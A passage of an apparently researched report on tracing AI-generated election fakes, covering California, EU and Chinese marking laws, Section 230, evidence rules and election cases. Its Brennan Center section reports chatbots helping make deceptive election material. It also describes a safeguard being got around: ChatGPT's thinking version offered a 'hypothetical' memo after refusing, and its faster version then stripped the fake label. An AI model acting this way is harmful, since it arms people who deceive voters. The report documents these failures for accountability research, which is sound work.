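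The unique identifier is the most promising item for tracing, though the act doesn't define it. A provider that logs each output under its identifier can trace the output to an account, but the act doesn't require such a log.

Each provider must also offer a free public tool that checks whether its own system created or altered a file. The tool must accept an upload or a link, let other software call it directly, and report the origin data it finds. It may not reveal personal information without that person's consent. A provider can instead send people to somebody else's tool, so several companies could share one. Google's SynthID portal might not qualify because it forbids automated bulk checks, although the act allows reasonable limits to prevent misuse.

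Providers may use personal information from a checked file only as far as the act strictly requires. On a cautious reading, a company whose tool recognized the car-park picture could not use that check to look up the account. It would need a separate complaint or a subpoena first.

### Licensees, platforms and penalties

Many apps run a model licensed from another company. That company must tell each licensee about the act. If the company learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, the company has 72 hours to end the license or notify the licensee. A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee doesn't report back, or admits that it has neither repaired the system nor stopped using it, the company must tell the state attorney general. The previous version of the act relied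 on revoking licenses, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

The act doesn't require the company to monitor its licensees, so someone else will usually have to find the fault. A fact-checker could trace an unmarked fake to an app, make test images to confirm that the app doesn't mark its output, and write to the company that licensed the model. The company could no longer claim ignorance, and its 72 hours would start.

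Starting January 1, 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires large platforms, those with more than two million monthly users, to detect origin data that follows widely adopted standards, tell users which generator made or substantially altered a file, and let users inspect the data. Platforms may not knowingly strip this data where keeping it is technically feasible. All eight platforms in The Washington Post's 2025 test removed the origin data from a Sora video, so most would have to change how they process uploads. Because the duty covers only data that follows a recognized standard, it fits Content Credentials better than one company's private watermark.

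A violator owes $5,000 per violation, and for providers and large platforms each day counts as a new violation. A year-long violation would cost them about $1.8 million, enough to close a small app but trivial for a large provider. Only the attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for the penalty, so a smeared candidate cannot sue for it.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text to mark the output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as artificial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which don't bind the courts, treat these as two linked duties, so a company that marks every file but gives outsiders no way to read the mark doesn't comply.

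The duty has applied since August 2, 2026, to systems that reach the market on or after that date. Providers of older systems had until December 2, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. An unmarked fake from October 2026 therefore does not prove a breach if it came from a service that launched in 2025. Providers also don't have to mark files their systems made before August 2.

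The EU requires much less information in the mark than California does. Under Article 50, the mark has to show that AI made or altered the content, but it doesn't have to include the model or the time. The guidelines add that marking concerns how content came about, not who created it, so providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. An EU mark will usually identify the company only because that company's detector recognizes the mark.

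The EU is stricter about edits. Its guidelines exempt ordinary lightening and darkening, but not extreme changes that alter a picture's meaning. A provider subject to EU law might therefore have to mark the image in which Levy Armstrong's face was darkened.

Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*, which about 190 organisations had joined by the end of July 2026. Companies that don't sign must prove by other means that their measures are adequate. IPTC (2026) summarises the main commitments for providers:

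- Attach digitally signed metadata and also add an imperceptible watermark.
- Keep any existing metadata marks in a file that a user uploads for editing, as far as is feasible.
- Forbid users to strip metadata, and offer free detection.
- By February 2, 2027, make detectors work together, for example with a public signpost in the file that shows which company's detector to use.

With the signpost, investigators would not have to try one company's checker after another. Keeping the marks on uploaded files would help when a fake passes through two companies' tools, like the picture of ballot tampering that the Brennan Center's researchers moved from Runway to Gemini.

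The code makes logging optional, although logs are the measure most likely to lead to an account. The first draft required fingerprinting and logging "where necessary", according to the law firm Freshfields. The EU's preference for collecting little personal data means that a provider can follow the code in full and still be unable to say who made a fake. But a log of everything that everybody generates would also record many people's lawful political jokes.

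National authorities enforce Article 50, and the Commission's AI Office does so when one company provides both the model and the system. Fines are capped at €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small company. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to an authority, but fines don't compensate them.

Article 50 also requires people who use AI professionally to label deepfakes visibly. A campaign consultant who posted the car-park picture would have to label it, but a private citizen acting in a purely personal capacity would not. The guidelines give deepfakes shared on social media as an example of exempt personal use. The generator's provider must mark the file in both cases.

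Platforms that only carry other people's content have no duties under Article 50, though the Commission encourages them to preserve marks. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires very large platforms to reduce risks to elections. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* finds that it is not yet clear whether the platform should be held responsible for carrying a deepfake or the provider for a failure of its marking.

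### China's labelling measures

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 1, 2025, apply to companies that offer generation services to the public. They require a visible or audible label, such as words on a picture or a spoken notice in a clip, and a metadata label that includes the provider's name or code and a number identifying the content. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them, so the required metadata label can be lost as easily as any other metadata. The "AIGC" labels on files from Kling and Happy Horse are metadata labels of this kind.

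Platforms must look for the metadata label and tell users what they find. If the label is missing but the user declares the content to be synthetic, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the user declares nothing either but the platform detects other signs of AI generation, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated content.

China's rules go furthest in connecting a file to a person. A user can ask for output without the visible label, but the provider must then make the user accept responsibility for labelling and keep records of who received the file for at least six months. Earlier rules on synthetic media required providers to verify users' real identities. A Chinese investigator with the provider's code and the content number may therefore be able to trace the file to a named person through one company. The same system lets the state identify people who satirize it,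 so its success at tracing is a weak argument for copying it elsewhere.

### Weights without a service

All three sets of rules work best when a company runs the generator, because whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether to mark its output.

EU law treats models and systems differently. A system under an open-source license must comply with Article 50, but someone who publishes only a model for others to build on has no marking duty. The Commission still encourages such publishers to mark at the model level. A company that builds an app on the model becomes its provider and must ensure that the app's output is marked. The publisher of Flux's weights would therefore have no Article 50 duty for the weights alone, but the provider of a photo app built on them would.

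California's definition of a generative AI system is broad enough to include a model, and since SB 1000 it has no minimum number of users. From January 1, 2027, a site that offers source code or model weights for download may not knowingly make available a system that doesn't place the required disclosures. This rule could apply to sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, and it gives them a reason to remove a model once somebody has shown them that it doesn't mark its output.

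The extent of that duty is uncertain. A publisher could argue that its package, as released, adds the disclosures, even if users can switch off the watermarking step, and that nothing harder to remove is technically feasible. An attorney general could answer that a mark users can switch off is not "extraordinarily difficult to remove". Strict enforcement might make many older models unavailable on large sites, although existing copies would keep working.

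| | California | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | Producers of any generative system publicly accessible in the state | Providers of generative systems on the EU market | Companies offering generation services to the public |
| What the mark must convey | Provider, system and version, time, identifier, created or altered | That AI made or altered the content | AI origin, provider's name or code, content number |
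| In force | August 2, 2026; current version September 30 | August 2, 2026; older systems December 2 | September 1, 2025 |
| Penalty | $5,000 per violation, per day | Up to €15 million or 3% of revenue | Set by other Chinese laws |
| Published weights | Probably covered; hosting sites covered from 2027 | Bare models exempt, complete systems covered | No separate rule; duties fall on the service |

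### From a match to a lawsuit

If the candidate in the car-park case lost the election and sued the generator's provider in an American court, they would first have to show that the picture more likely than not came from that generator, which is the standard of proof in a civil case. With the forensic tool from the earlier example, a match alone would meet that standard only if the model had made more than about 3% of the relevant fakes. A trusted signed record would be much stronger evidence, and the provider's own logs could settle the question if the court ordered the company to produce them. With an open-weight model, even a perfect match wouldn't show who ran it.

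Forensic evidence cannot establish the next element, a legal duty. The marking laws create duties, but they leave the penalties to public authorities. The candidate might argue that a breach of California's act is evidence of negligence, as American courts often accept when a safety law protects people like the plaintiff. Legislators mentioned election integrity in the findings of SB 1000, which would help this argument. The company could answer that the act is meant to help viewers check what they see, not to protect the person in the picture.

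General negligence law is a possible alternative, since a provider that bans clones of candidates has foreseen that somebody might make one. But American courts are reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's deliberate deception, and they usually handle damaged reputations under defamation law. Defamation law requires a candidate to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. A provider whose software generated the picture automatically will usually have known nothing about it until it spread.

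Some laws put a duty on toolmakers. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, allows claims against anyone who knowingly supplies software whose primary purpose is to imitate a particular person without permission. It could apply to an add-on trained on photographs of one candidate, but is unlikely to apply to a general image generator.

To prove breach, the candidate needs evidence about the company's conduct, and fresh samples from the service are better evidence than one unmarked file. If a service failed to mark one image in a hundred, a test of 200 new images would find at least one failure about 87% of the time. If the complaint is that the service should have refused the request, the prompt is the main evidence. A filter could easily have caught a request that named the candidate and asked for an image of them taking a bribe. It would have had more trouble with "a man in a grey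 suit takes an envelope" and an uploaded photo of a face.

Causation may be the hardest element. The company can argue that the maker would otherwise have used another generator, which is plausible because free open-weight models are available. It can also blame the person who chose to deceive voters and the platform that spread the picture. If the breach was a missing mark, the candidate must show that a mark would have changed something. Instagram labelled few of the AI images in Indicator's March 2026 audit, so until recently a mark often would have made no difference to viewers. The candidate's argument will become stronger in 2027, when California requires large platforms to show users what the marks contain. The candidate would still have to prove how much harm the fake did, and lost votes are very hard to count.

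The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Plaintiffs can recover for injury, property damage and lost data, but not for harm to their reputation or a lost election.

### Does Section 230 protect a generator?

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". This is the main reason people who sue Facebook over a user's post usually lose. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. The dispute over generators is whether the company that runs one is itself a content provider.

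The case against immunity starts from that definition. A user types a sentence, and the model draws the candidate's face, the developer, the envelope and the light in the car park, so the company does more than pass on somebody else's content. During arguments in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI that writes poetry goes beyond selecting or analyzing other people's material and would not be protected, though his remark was not a ruling. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it doesn't cover generative AI.

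Defenders of immunity reply that a generator makes nothing until a user asks, and that the user usually supplies the lie, so the provider resembles the maker of a photo editor. Some add that a model only recombines material other people made, much as a search engine displays extracts from websites. This second argument is weaker for a photorealistic fake, because no image in the training data showed the event the fake depicts. Defenders also argue that immunity ends weak cases early, and that small companies may not survive the cost of a full trial.

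Existing case law suggests a test for whether generator providers have immunity, but it does not settle the question. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court asked whether the website had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. The site lost its immunity for questions that required users to state preferences about matters such as sex and family status, but kept it for an open text box where users could write whatever they liked.

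The outcome of that test for the car-park picture depends heavily on the prompt. If the user asked for a picture of the candidate taking a bribe, the false accusation came from the user, and the provider has a good argument for immunity. If the user asked only for the candidate talking to the developer and the model added the envelope, the provider contributed the defamatory part. A court might also decide that realism itself is a material contribution, since viewers would have ignored the same accusation in a cartoon. The provider's logs, or a signed record that includes the prompt, could therefore matter as much to immunity as to tracing.

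Two early lawsuits over chatbot output left open whether Section 230 covers it, because neither company relied on that immunity. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a radio host's defamation suit, and a Florida federal judge let most claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go forward. Section 230 also wouldn't obviously block enforcement of a marking law, which concerns the provider's own disclosure and not anything a user said.

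The same company can both generate a fake and host it. If X's chatbot Grok generated a fake picture and a user posted it on X, Section 230 would probably protect X for hosting the post, but it is unclear whether it would protect X for generating the picture. Proof that the picture came from Grok could therefore decide whether a claim against X survives.

### State election laws aim at the publisher

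Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* reports that there are no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among state laws. Most of the state laws that courts have examined apply to whoever distributes a deceptive clip, and knowing which generator made the clip adds nothing to a case under those laws.

In a typical dispute in Montana, a political committee called Accountability in State Government sent voters mailers attacking candidates. Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law* reports that the mailers altered real photos of candidates to add pride flags and buttons, and accused them of pushing a "woke agenda". Candidates complained to the state's campaign regulator about the committee. Within 60 days of an election, Montana's law requires a disclaimer on AI-generated ads that depict a candidate with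 intent to injure their reputation or deceive voters. Violators risk fines and, according to the committee's lawyers, up to two years in prison.

In September 2026 a federal judge, Susan Watters, found that Montana's deepfake law probably violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech (MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026)). Her order stops the state from enforcing the law against the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, but leaves it in place for everyone else. The committee and Bartel's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute had relied on earlier rulings from California and Hawaii in their brief (HLLI, 2026).

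The California cases began when Christopher Kohls, who made the Harris parody and publishes as Mr Reagan, sued in September 2024 over two new state laws. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election deepfakes. The state called such fakes lies that cause "specific tangible harms", while the plaintiffs argued that the law would chill political speech and make platforms answer for their users' posts (Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). Judge John Mendez struck down AB 2655 in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230. Later that month he struck down the other law, AB 2839, which applied to people who distributed such fakes, on free-speech grounds.

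A Hawaii judge reached a similar result in January 2026, finding that the state's ban on "materially deceptive media" in elections discriminated by content and by speaker (The Washington Times, 2026). Minnesota's ban remains in force for a procedural reason. The legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask for an emergency order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

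These rulings make marking duties look like the safer kind of regulation in the United States. California's act applies to images regardless of their subject, so a court is less likely to see it as a restriction on political opinions. A provider could still object that the state is compelling it to speak, and developers who regard publishing code as speech might challenge the hosting-site rule.

### Attribution results as evidence

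A party that wants an American federal court to accept an attribution result will usually call an expert. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, that party must show that the testimony will probably help the court, rests on enough data and applies reliable methods properly. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, judges have asked whether anybody has tested the method, how often it errs, what standards govern its use, and whether other experts have reviewed and accepted it.

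Error rates would be a problem for several of the tools described earlier. Pindrop published no error rate for its finding about the Biden robocall, and an opposing lawyer could object that the published rates for image classifiers and SynthID weren't measured on pictures that had circulated online.

Signed records and account logs fit the rules better. A party can authenticate a computer-generated record by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process gives accurate results. A qualified person can often do this in a written certificate. A provider's logs can also qualify as business records. The judge would still have to decide whether the record proves anything about a particular person.

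The rules are less clear when there is no expert, for example when a lawyer uploads the car-park picture to a public checker and offers a printout of the result as evidence. A proposed Rule 707, on machine-generated evidence, would make judges apply Rule 702's reliability tests to such output, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published it for comment in August 2025, and the comment period closed in February 2026. It needs approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court and then goes to Congress, so it could not take effect before December 2027.

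The Gemini fault of July 2026 is a good argument for such a rule. A printout from the second file in a chat would have looked as authoritative as one from the first, but a judge who asked how the tool worked might have discovered the fault. Critics can reasonably reply that judges can already ask, and that a rule for evidence offered without an expert may encourage lawyers not to use one.

Courts also face the opposite problem, when someone offers a fake as genuine evidence. In June 2026 the New York federal judge developing policy on this had just become the subject of an AI video, according to Law360's *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule*. A draft rule that the judiciary's evidence committee held in reserve in 2025 would first require the challenger to produce evidence that AI had fabricated the item. The party offering it would then have to prove that it was probably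 authentic. A SynthID match could meet the first requirement, but finding no mark would do little to help the other side prove authenticity.

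## What platforms, authorities and labs did in election cases

Platforms and regulators have usually acted on an election fake because it was false or impersonated somebody, which they could establish without identifying the generator. The clearest exception is still the Biden robocall, after which ElevenLabs reportedly suspended an account. In the 2026 US midterms, campaigns and political groups openly paid for AI attack ads. The sponsors were already known, but identifying the tool could show whether a customer had broken the provider's rules, which vary widely. When the Brennan Center repeated its spring tests of image generators in October 2026, only OpenAI had clearly improved its safeguards.

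### Slovakia, Ireland and Canada

The Slovak recording spread on Facebook in the two days before the September 30, 2023 vote, when Slovak rules restrict campaigning and election coverage. Michal Šimečka, the party leader whose voice it imitated, called it fake, as did Monika Tódová, the journalist who seemed to be talking to him. Fact-checkers reported signs of AI, but nobody publicly established which voice generator had made it. Identifying the generator would not have made the recording easier to remove, because Meta's deepfake ban then covered video but not audio.

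In the last days before Ireland's presidential election of October 24, 2025, a fake video bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Meta removed the video and the account that posted it under its rules against impersonation, and Ireland's media regulator contacted the company about its duties under EU law. Neither step depended on knowing which generator made the video, and nobody publicly named it. Connolly was still running, so her own denial showed the video was false faster than any forensic comparison could have.

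In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between April 24 and 29, 2025, around Canada's federal election on April 28. They ran the images through a detector, which flagged 5.86% as AI-generated, with the highest share on X (7.9%). When they counted views on X six months later, the flagged posts had drawn 0.52% of the total, and the politically harmful ones 0.12%.

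About half of the flagged images were harmless political jokes or had nothing to do with politics. The accounts that posted the most fakes mostly had small followings. Realistic political fakes that imitated news photographs were less common than openly insulting or conspiratorial ones but drew more views.

In a test on 1,220 images from the same kind of posts, the detector caught 77.9% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real pictures. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true share of fakes would be about 6.6%, and roughly one flagged image in eight would be real. Correcting for these errors doesn't change the finding that harmful fakes reached few people.

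The study names no generator because its detector decides only whether AI made an image. The team could have tried to identify the generators too, since it had trained the detector largely on OpenFake, the collection on which the patch classifier described earlier picked the right generator 95% of the time. A breakdown by generator would have been less accurate on reposted pictures, but it might have shown whether a few companies' tools made most of the harmful images. Campaigners would then have known which companies to press.

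X does not seem to have treated the fakes differently from other posts. Six months after the election, 13.8% of the posts with flagged images were no longer on the site, compared with 13.0% of the rest. Users may have deleted some of the missing posts themselves.

### Midterm ads with public sponsors

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising, has been counting AI ads during the 2026 campaign. Its first count, in May, found 33 ads that had cost about $20 million. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put the total at 164 ads and just under $80 million by early September. The count had reached 220 ads and $137 million by October 11, according to Solender's Axios article *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026).

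Researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project find political ads that use AI by looking for AI disclaimers, following news reports, and watching ads for scenes that look generated. They consider their count too low, because viewers often can't tell that an ad used AI and no federal rule requires a disclaimer. As of September, 69% of the ads they had found had no disclaimer. Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80% of the ads, and pro-Democratic sponsors 11%.

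Solender describes ads from six races:

| Race | Sponsor | Invented scene | Disclosure of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, Senate | Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC aligned with Senate Republicans | Democrat Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments | None |
| Texas, Senate | Republican Ken Paxton's campaign | Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible with crayon and reciting an invented version of Genesis | Not reported |
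| Michigan, Senate | Front Line Action, a super PAC | Democrat Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game whose cards include "Celebrate 9/11" | Written and spoken |
| Pennsylvania, governor | Republican Stacy Garrity's campaign | Governor Josh Shapiro boasting that he fast-tracked data centers for donors | The fake Shapiro says that AI made the ad |
| New York, governor | Republican Bruce Blakeman's campaign | Governor Kathy Hochul at an expensive dinner | On-screen text that presents the ad as AI's work |
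| Kentucky, 6th House district | No Going Back PAC | Democrat Zach Dembo staring into the camera | Not reported |

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. The Ossoff ads draw on reports of his campaign's spending on hair and makeup. Ossoff said on C-SPAN that the ad should come down immediately, but Georgia doesn't require sponsors to disclose the use of AI. Four states ban some uses of deepfakes in political ads, and another 27 require disclosure.

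Talarico told NBC that he had tried to ban such videos while in the Texas legislature. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a bill requiring disclosure passed the Texas House in 2025 but stalled in the state Senate. Under federal law, a television station may refuse a super PAC's ad but may not censor a candidate's own ad, whatever tool made it. Ossoff could therefore ask stations to drop the Senate Leadership Fund's ads, but Talarico could not expect them to drop Paxton's.

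Solender's article doesn't name a generator for any of the six or quote any AI company. The people it quotes argue about whether the scenes are fair. Front Line Action, for example, told CNN its ad was grounded in El-Sayed's own statements and documented reporting.

### What naming the tool would add

If an OpenAI tool generated the beauty-salon scenes, the sponsor may have broken the company's rules. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits "scaled campaign messaging", including images and video, for or against a candidate, though it lets campaigns use the tools for work such as planning and internal briefings. The ad attacks a candidate, Ossoff, but a handful of television spots may not count as "scaled". Bernard's *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) interprets the phrase as aimed at mass-produced messages tailored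 to small groups of voters. It also notes that OpenAI's formal usage policy is broader and bans any use for political campaigning.

If xAI's Grok had generated the same scenes, xAI might have had no rule to enforce, since Bernard found no clear election policy there. Whether an ad violates the provider's rules can therefore depend on which generator made it.

Anyone with a good copy of an ad could try to find out which generator made it. Google's SynthID portal could check each segment for several companies' marks, and checking all 220 ads would be feasible despite its daily upload cap. This could also reveal AI scenes that Wesleyan's staff had missed. Because advertising agencies often combine several tools, a company whose mark was found would still have to check its records.

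Even then, enforcement would apply to the agency's account. The ad would stay on the air, and the agency could make the next one with another generator. Because the sponsors of the ads are already known, this is a weaker remedy than in the robocall case, where the account was a lead to the name of an individual who had tried to stay hidden.

The next table sets the election cases side by side, including three that earlier sections tell in full.

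| Case | Generator named, and on what evidence | Who acted | On what ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia, 2023, fake recording | None | Fact-checkers | Signs of AI in the audio |
| New Hampshire, 2024, robocall | ElevenLabs, by forensic match and later the maker's account | ElevenLabs, reportedly; the FCC and the courts | Its own rules; caller ID and voter-protection laws |
| Canada, 2025, image posts | None; the detector answered only "AI or not" | X removed flagged and other posts at similar rates | None stated |
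| Ireland, 2025, fake news bulletin | None | Meta; the media regulator | Impersonation; EU platform law |
| United States, 2026, McConnell and ballot-box pictures | OpenAI and Google, by watermark | Fact-checkers | The scenes were false |
| United States, 2026, attack ads | None in Solender's survey | The candidates, by public protest | The scenes were misleading |

Attack ads were only a small part of what platforms dealt with before the vote. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that by October 26 the rating company NewsGuard had recorded 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms, more than half of them on X. NewsGuard did not establish how many involved AI. The article also cites the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, which found that platforms had shifted some election oversight from professional staff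 and fact-checkers to automated systems and users. A smaller professional staff gives fact-checkers fewer people to take a watermark result to.

### The rules at six companies

In March 2026, Senator Mark Warner wrote to technology companies urging them to prevent deceptive election content. He described their voluntary pledges and a patchwork of state laws as among the only meaningful protections before the midterms (Warner, 2026). The pledges are hard to compare because some companies write rules for their generators and others only for their platforms. The table combines Bernard's June 2026 survey, OpenAI's October update, a 2025 test of how generators treat real people, and older evidence on ElevenLabs and Midjourney.

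| Company | Rules on elections | Treatment of real people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans election interference, discouraging people from voting, deception about a file's AI origin, and scaled campaign messaging | Public figures can opt out of its image generator |
| Google | Bans deception in Search and ads and has election rules for YouTube; its election page sets out no limits for its generators | Gemini has made realistic pictures of some politicians since October 2025; politicians can use YouTube's tool for finding copies of their likeness |
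| xAI | No clear election policy | Grok drew every public figure in the 2025 test |
| Meta | Terms for its Llama models ban creating disinformation; its election statement covers labels and influence campaigns but no safeguards for Meta AI | Meta AI refused one public figure, Taylor Swift, in the 2025 test |
| ElevenLabs | Has election policies and some safeguards | In 2024, allowed clones of politicians only as obvious parody |
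| Midjourney | In 2024, banned images for campaigns or to influence an election | In 2024, pledged to block pictures of Biden and Trump |

In 2025, researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism research institute at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest, according to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025). ChatGPT generated images of about half of them, including Kamala Harris, JD Vance and every candidate for mayor of New York. Sora, then OpenAI's new video app, blocked depictions of people who had not consented. OpenAI justified the difference by saying that highly realistic video and audio raise particular concerns about likeness and deception.

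Several companies have loosened their rules since 2024. OpenAI says it rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates in the month before the 2024 election. In 2025 it released a new image model with fewer restrictions. Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behavior, argued that employees of AI companies shouldn't decide what people may create. Google followed with a Gemini release that October. Campaigns have become bolder too. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study in which political actors were still wary of generative AI because they feared a backlash, and an analyst who thinks the Trump administration's regular use of AI images has since made the practice seem normal.

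There are good arguments for letting people depict politicians. Satirists have always put real people in invented scenes, and a filter that blocks a senator's name also blocks cartoonists and teachers. But a company with a permissive rule has less to enforce when someone traces a fake to it.

A strict rule can also fail in practice. Midjourney's guidelines prohibited images meant to influence an election, but in March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, found that the generator produced election disinformation in 65% of test runs. Midjourney pledged to block pictures of the two presidential candidates. Later that year, the group's *Fake Image Factories II* (2024) reported that Midjourney still made misleading images of Biden or Trump in 50% of tests.

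### The Brennan Center's tests

The Brennan Center ran a more varied set of tests on AI tools between February and August 2026. Lawrence Norden, one of seven co-authors, described the method to Hendrix in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026).

The researchers first posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and put false claims to six chatbots, drawing on the profiles and posts of real election deniers. All six disputed every claim, even under repeated pressure, but half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation.

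Next, the researchers tried to produce fake evidence for the same theories:

1. They asked the chatbots how to make such material as convincing as possible, and all of them helped.
2. They asked for 100 ready-made prompts that anybody could paste into an image or video generator. Most chatbots refused at this point. Grok warned that some of the material could lead to civil unrest, observed that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities, and wrote the prompts. In a later run it left out the remark about the list but still wrote them.
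3. They entered the prompts into a range of image, video and audio tools. Every tool produced some deceptive material. One picture showed somebody pushing a pile of mail ballots into a drop box, and another showed an invented raid on an event for registering voters. There was also a forged federal memo claiming that ineligible voters numbered in the millions.

Norden said every tool produced "at least a decent number" of deceptive items. Without failure rates, this can't be used to rank the companies, but it shows that nobody needed an obscure or downloaded model to make this material. The people behind such a fake could have used a closed service that keeps records.

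Sometimes a tool helped a user get around its own safeguards. ChatGPT's slower "thinking" version refused to draw a document showing a federal cover-up of election fraud, but offered a version marked as fake from a "Department of Hypothetical Security". The researchers accepted, then asked ChatGPT's faster version to remove the mark and restore the Department of Homeland Security's name, which it did at once. If someone did this from one account, OpenAI's records could show the refusal, the offer and the removal of the mark in sequence, which would be strong evidence of intent. That evidence would be harder to assemble if the user moved a picture from one company's tool to another's, as the researchers did with Runway and Gemini.

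In the last test, most chatbots failed to recognize the fakes as AI-generated, including ones they had made. Some tied a fake to a real event or credited it to a real photographer. Gemini's early failures are surprising because it had been able to check for Google's watermark since November 2025. It may have failed because users have to ask about the watermark specifically, and the researchers asked a more general question, as a voter probably would.

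Ahmed (2026) reports in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* on a further check made after California's transparency act took effect on August 2. Most chatbots weren't looking for the digital labels that the act requires in generated images. Norden named Gemini as the exception. After August 2 it checked the metadata, did better, and was more careful, telling users what it had found and advising them to look for other evidence. A chatbot that doesn't look for the labels isn't necessarily breaching the act, because the free checking tool that the act requires can be a separate web page, like OpenAI's.

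### The October retest

In October the researchers reran their image prompts on the six generators they had tested in the spring. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, concluded that only one company, which Ahmed identified as OpenAI, had made real safety improvements. ChatGPT now responded to prompts about election fraud with cartoons instead of the realistic fakes it had occasionally produced in the spring. The gap between its two versions had also closed. When asked for the fake Homeland Security memo, the faster version drew a cartoon of it and the slower one refused.

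Two generators had become more useful to a forger. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. Gemini's images were more realistic and no longer had a visible mark. Investigators could still trace them by Google's invisible watermark, but a visible mark, like the Gemini logo on the fake ballot-box picture, helps people who never check for a watermark see that an image is synthetic.

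The evidence of a change is stronger for ChatGPT than for Meta AI. Generators can give different answers to the same prompt, so Meta AI's single change from refusal to compliance might be partly due to chance. ChatGPT's change was consistent across prompts, and OpenAI confirmed it in an October 20 update, saying that requests for images "depicting election interference or that may discourage voting" now produce stylized illustrations.

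### What prompted the changes

In its update, OpenAI says the cartoons are meant to reduce the risk that people mistake an invented scene for documentary evidence, but it doesn't explain why it acted when it did. Possible reasons include the approaching midterms and the Brennan Center's August findings. The findings may have had some influence, since the new safeguard covers much the same scenes as the center's prompts.

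No traced fake explains the new safeguard equally well. The best-known political fake linked to OpenAI that summer showed Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. The safeguard would not have stopped it, because the image neither depicts election interference nor discourages voting. By its terms, the safeguard wouldn't stop a scene like Ossoff's beauty treatments either, although the ban on campaign messaging might.

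The table shows what is known about this change and several others.

| Change | What came before it | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs reportedly suspends the robocall maker's account, January 2024 | Pindrop traced the voice | None in public |
| Gemini stops repeating its first watermark answer, July 2026 | Lead Stories published tests showing the fault | Google confirmed a fix |
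| Gemini consults image metadata, August 2026 | California's act took effect | None reported |
| ChatGPT turns election-interference scenes into cartoons, October 2026 | The Brennan Center published its tests, and the midterms approached | To keep invented scenes from passing as evidence |
| Gemini drops its visible mark, by October 2026 | Unknown | None reported |

Only the first of these came after a fake was traced, and it affected one customer. The repair to Gemini is the clearest case of outside testing changing a product. The only evidence linking California's act to Gemini's use of metadata is their timing.

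AI companies have replied politely to the Brennan Center but without specifics. The center contacted all the major ones on the day its August report came out, and Norden said that everybody had been receptive to talking, though this was not a commitment. He noted that the companies had not consulted the center before. He was less hopeful about the promises that technology companies made together in Munich before the 2024 elections. As far as he could tell, the website that had held the agreement was gone, and the companies had not recently reported on how well they were keeping it.
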